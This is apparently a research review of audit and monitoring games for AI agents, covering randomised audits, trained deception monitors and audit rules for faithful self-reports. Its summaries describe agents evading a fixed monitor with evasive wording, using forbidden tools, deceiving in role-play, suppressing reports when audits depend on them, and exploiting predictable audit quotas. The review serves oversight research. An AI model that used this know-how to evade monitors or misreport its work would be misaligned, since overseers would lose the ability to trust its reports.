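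The solver's caution carried over to LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. It gave wrong answers on 57% of 400 tasks, compared with 84% for the pair trained on rewards of 0 or 1. But its overall value to the principal was lower than that of the untrained model, which was wrong 85% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lower value to excessive abstention on an unfamiliar mix of problems. But when the solver was forced to answer the problems it had declined, 99% of its answers were wrong, so abstaining lost almost no correct solutions. The scoring probably matters more. A wrong program is worth 0.5 to the principal if the auditor exposes it, while an abstention is worth only 0.1. If the auditor catches more than 73% of errors, a solver that always answers wrongly scores higher than one that always abstains.

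The experiment also depends on a judge that is nearly always right, which is possible here because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Critics can fairly object that many training methods succeed when a reliable check exists, even one that takes a lot of time or money. Getting good behaviour is harder where nobody can check the answer. Replacing the tests with a human or a debate between models would reintroduce the errors and false accusations of noisy audits, and the coding experiment doesn't measure how the pair would perform under those conditions.

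### Can a model randomise?

A mixed equilibrium requires an auditor whose decisions the agent cannot predict. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on a version of Matching Pennies in which one player's prize for one action goes up. In equilibrium, that player still chooses the action half the time, and only the opponent's behaviour changes.

When the models reasoned before answering, they chose the action with the largest prize between 95% and 99.7% of the time. People in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time. This is an extreme case of the own-incentive effect that Rauhut found among his inspectors. Many models worked out the equilibrium correctly but then picked a single action, and one wrote, "But since I have to pick one".

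In a simpler task, Foster told the models the exact probability with which to choose each option. When the probabilities were unequal, the models that reasoned chose the likelier option almost every time. The targets included 25% and 33%, so an auditor instructed to check 30% of cases would probably check almost none. The agent in the running example could then cheat every time and keep its gain of 3.

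Showing the models their earlier choices did not solve the problem. When told to choose an option one third of the time, two of them filled a quota instead of choosing at random. Gemma 4 chose the option exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. Random choice would produce that count in about 12. An agent that counted the audits could tell when the quota was full.

A random-number tool reduced the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. In the game, though, the models could choose whether to use the tool, and Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Even with the tool available, opponents could earn 4% to 14% more than their equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. A principal that wants random audits should therefore draw the random numbers itself.

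Foster's results are strong evidence against using the mixed equilibrium to predict how models behave when they are only given a description of a game. They are less direct evidence about trained auditors. An auditor that sees a different program each time can follow a fixed rule and still audit 30% of programs overall. This is similar to Harsanyi's purification, where players with private differences follow fixed rules but their choices still vary overall. The fixed rule is safe only if the solver cannot learn which programs go unaudited.

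### Monitors that learn and monitors that don't

Training against a fixed monitor can teach an agent to evade it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained agents on tasks with a hidden shortcut, such as looking up an answer with a forbidden tool. When rewarded only for success, agents in the search task used the tool almost every time. Adding a fixed monitor reduced deception at first, but deception then rose sharply. Once an evasive wording got past the monitor, training reinforced it.

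Li and colleagues therefore trained the monitor as well. It reads everything the agent did and either accuses the agent of a specific deception, citing evidence, or reports that it found none. A verifier, which does not learn, checks the claim. The monitor receives a reward of up to 1 for a sound accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no deception, and as low as −1 for a false claim. A confirmed accusation also reduces the agent's reward.

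| Agent: Qwen3-8B | Monitor not trained | Monitor trained |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tool use, search task | 24.8% | 0% |
| Success without forbidden tools, search task | 37.6% | 47.4% |
| Success without forbidden tools, shopping task | 80.5% | 85.9% |
| Deception in role-playing | 96.6% | 7.2% |

The role-playing figures have wide margins of error, and an agent trained with general safety data but no monitor deceived only 18.1% of the time. Still, a trained monitor also helped two smaller agents, and a 3B monitor controlled the 8B agent about as well as an 8B monitor did.

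This game avoids the central difficulty of the audit game because the monitor reads every case and loses nothing by doing so or by correctly clearing an honest agent. In the usual notation, *c* and *w* are both zero, so the proof that honesty cannot be certain doesn't apply. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, every equilibrium of their game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. The experiments support their training method but cannot show whether a supervisor would keep spending resources on auditing an honest agent.

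Li and colleagues extend the proof to imperfect verifiers whose average error on any single case is less than 0.5. When the agent is honest, a correct clean report then scores above −0.5 and a false accusation scores below −0.5, so the monitor still does best by telling the truth. But they check the condition using error rates averaged over many cases. A verifier can be right 91% of the time overall and still be wrong every time about one kind of deception, which an agent might discover during training.

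### What models do under different audit rules

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the audits in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. Their models answered questions and then reported how much each detail of the question had influenced the answer. A verifier can check a report by changing one detail several times and counting how often the answer changes. It has the resources to check only some details. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its report and the verifier's result.

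Suppose that changing a detail alters the answer half the time and that each check makes three changes. A truthful report of 0.5 has an average loss of about 0.08, only because three trials give a noisy estimate, while a false report of 0 has an average loss of 0.33. But if the verifier concentrates on the details reported as important, a model that reports 0 for everything escapes all checks and loses nothing. Truthful reporting is the best strategy only if the model's reports cannot lower its chance of an audit.

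Choosing some checks independently of the report, like randomly reviewing cases that a supervisor has passed, can restore the incentive to report truthfully. The share needed depends on the noise. If every detail matters half the time, truthful reports do better than reports of all zeros only when more than 25% of the checks are independent. With ten changes per check, about 9% is enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models on this choice. When the prompt spelled out the payoffs, the models switched almost completely between truthful and suppressed reports as the audit rule changed. They switched much less when the prompt described only how the audits worked. This supports the theory's account of an agent facing a committed supervisor, at least for models that don't have to work out the payoffs themselves. It doesn't show whether training under the same rule would produce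 the same behaviour.

The evidence on penalties is weaker. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model decide how much to contribute to a common pool, and a manager may punish them. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. But the groups with a manager could also talk to each other, and in another experiment communication alone raised Grok 3's rate from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen Plus reached 62% with communication alone and between 56% and 76% with a manager. Punishment may therefore have added little. The manager also saw every contribution for free, so it never had to decide whether an audit was worth the cost.

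### The missing tests

None of these experiments trains an agent together with an auditor that loses reward by auditing, while changing only the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues' setup could do this with few changes. One pair would train with a penalty of 1 for an exposed error and another with a penalty of 2, with all other rewards the same. If the pairs play the mixed equilibrium, the heavier penalty should lead to fewer tests but just as many wrong programs, whereas under quantal response it should reduce both.

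Before seeing the program, the auditor would have to decide whether to test it. Otherwise the program would be evidence about the solver's honesty, and when such evidence is informative, a heavier penalty can reduce dishonesty even in equilibrium. The solver would also need a real choice between honest and dishonest work, because a penalty cannot make it solve a problem beyond its ability.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that adaptive rewards can hold a pair of models near a good state that would not last under fixed ones. Another experiment could test this by continuing to train their final solver and auditor with the reward table fixed, using several runs to allow for chance. If wrong answers stayed at 28.6%, the good state would not need a controller. If they rose again under every fixed table but not under the controller, that would be the first direct evidence that the controller stabilises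 behaviour that is otherwise unstable.
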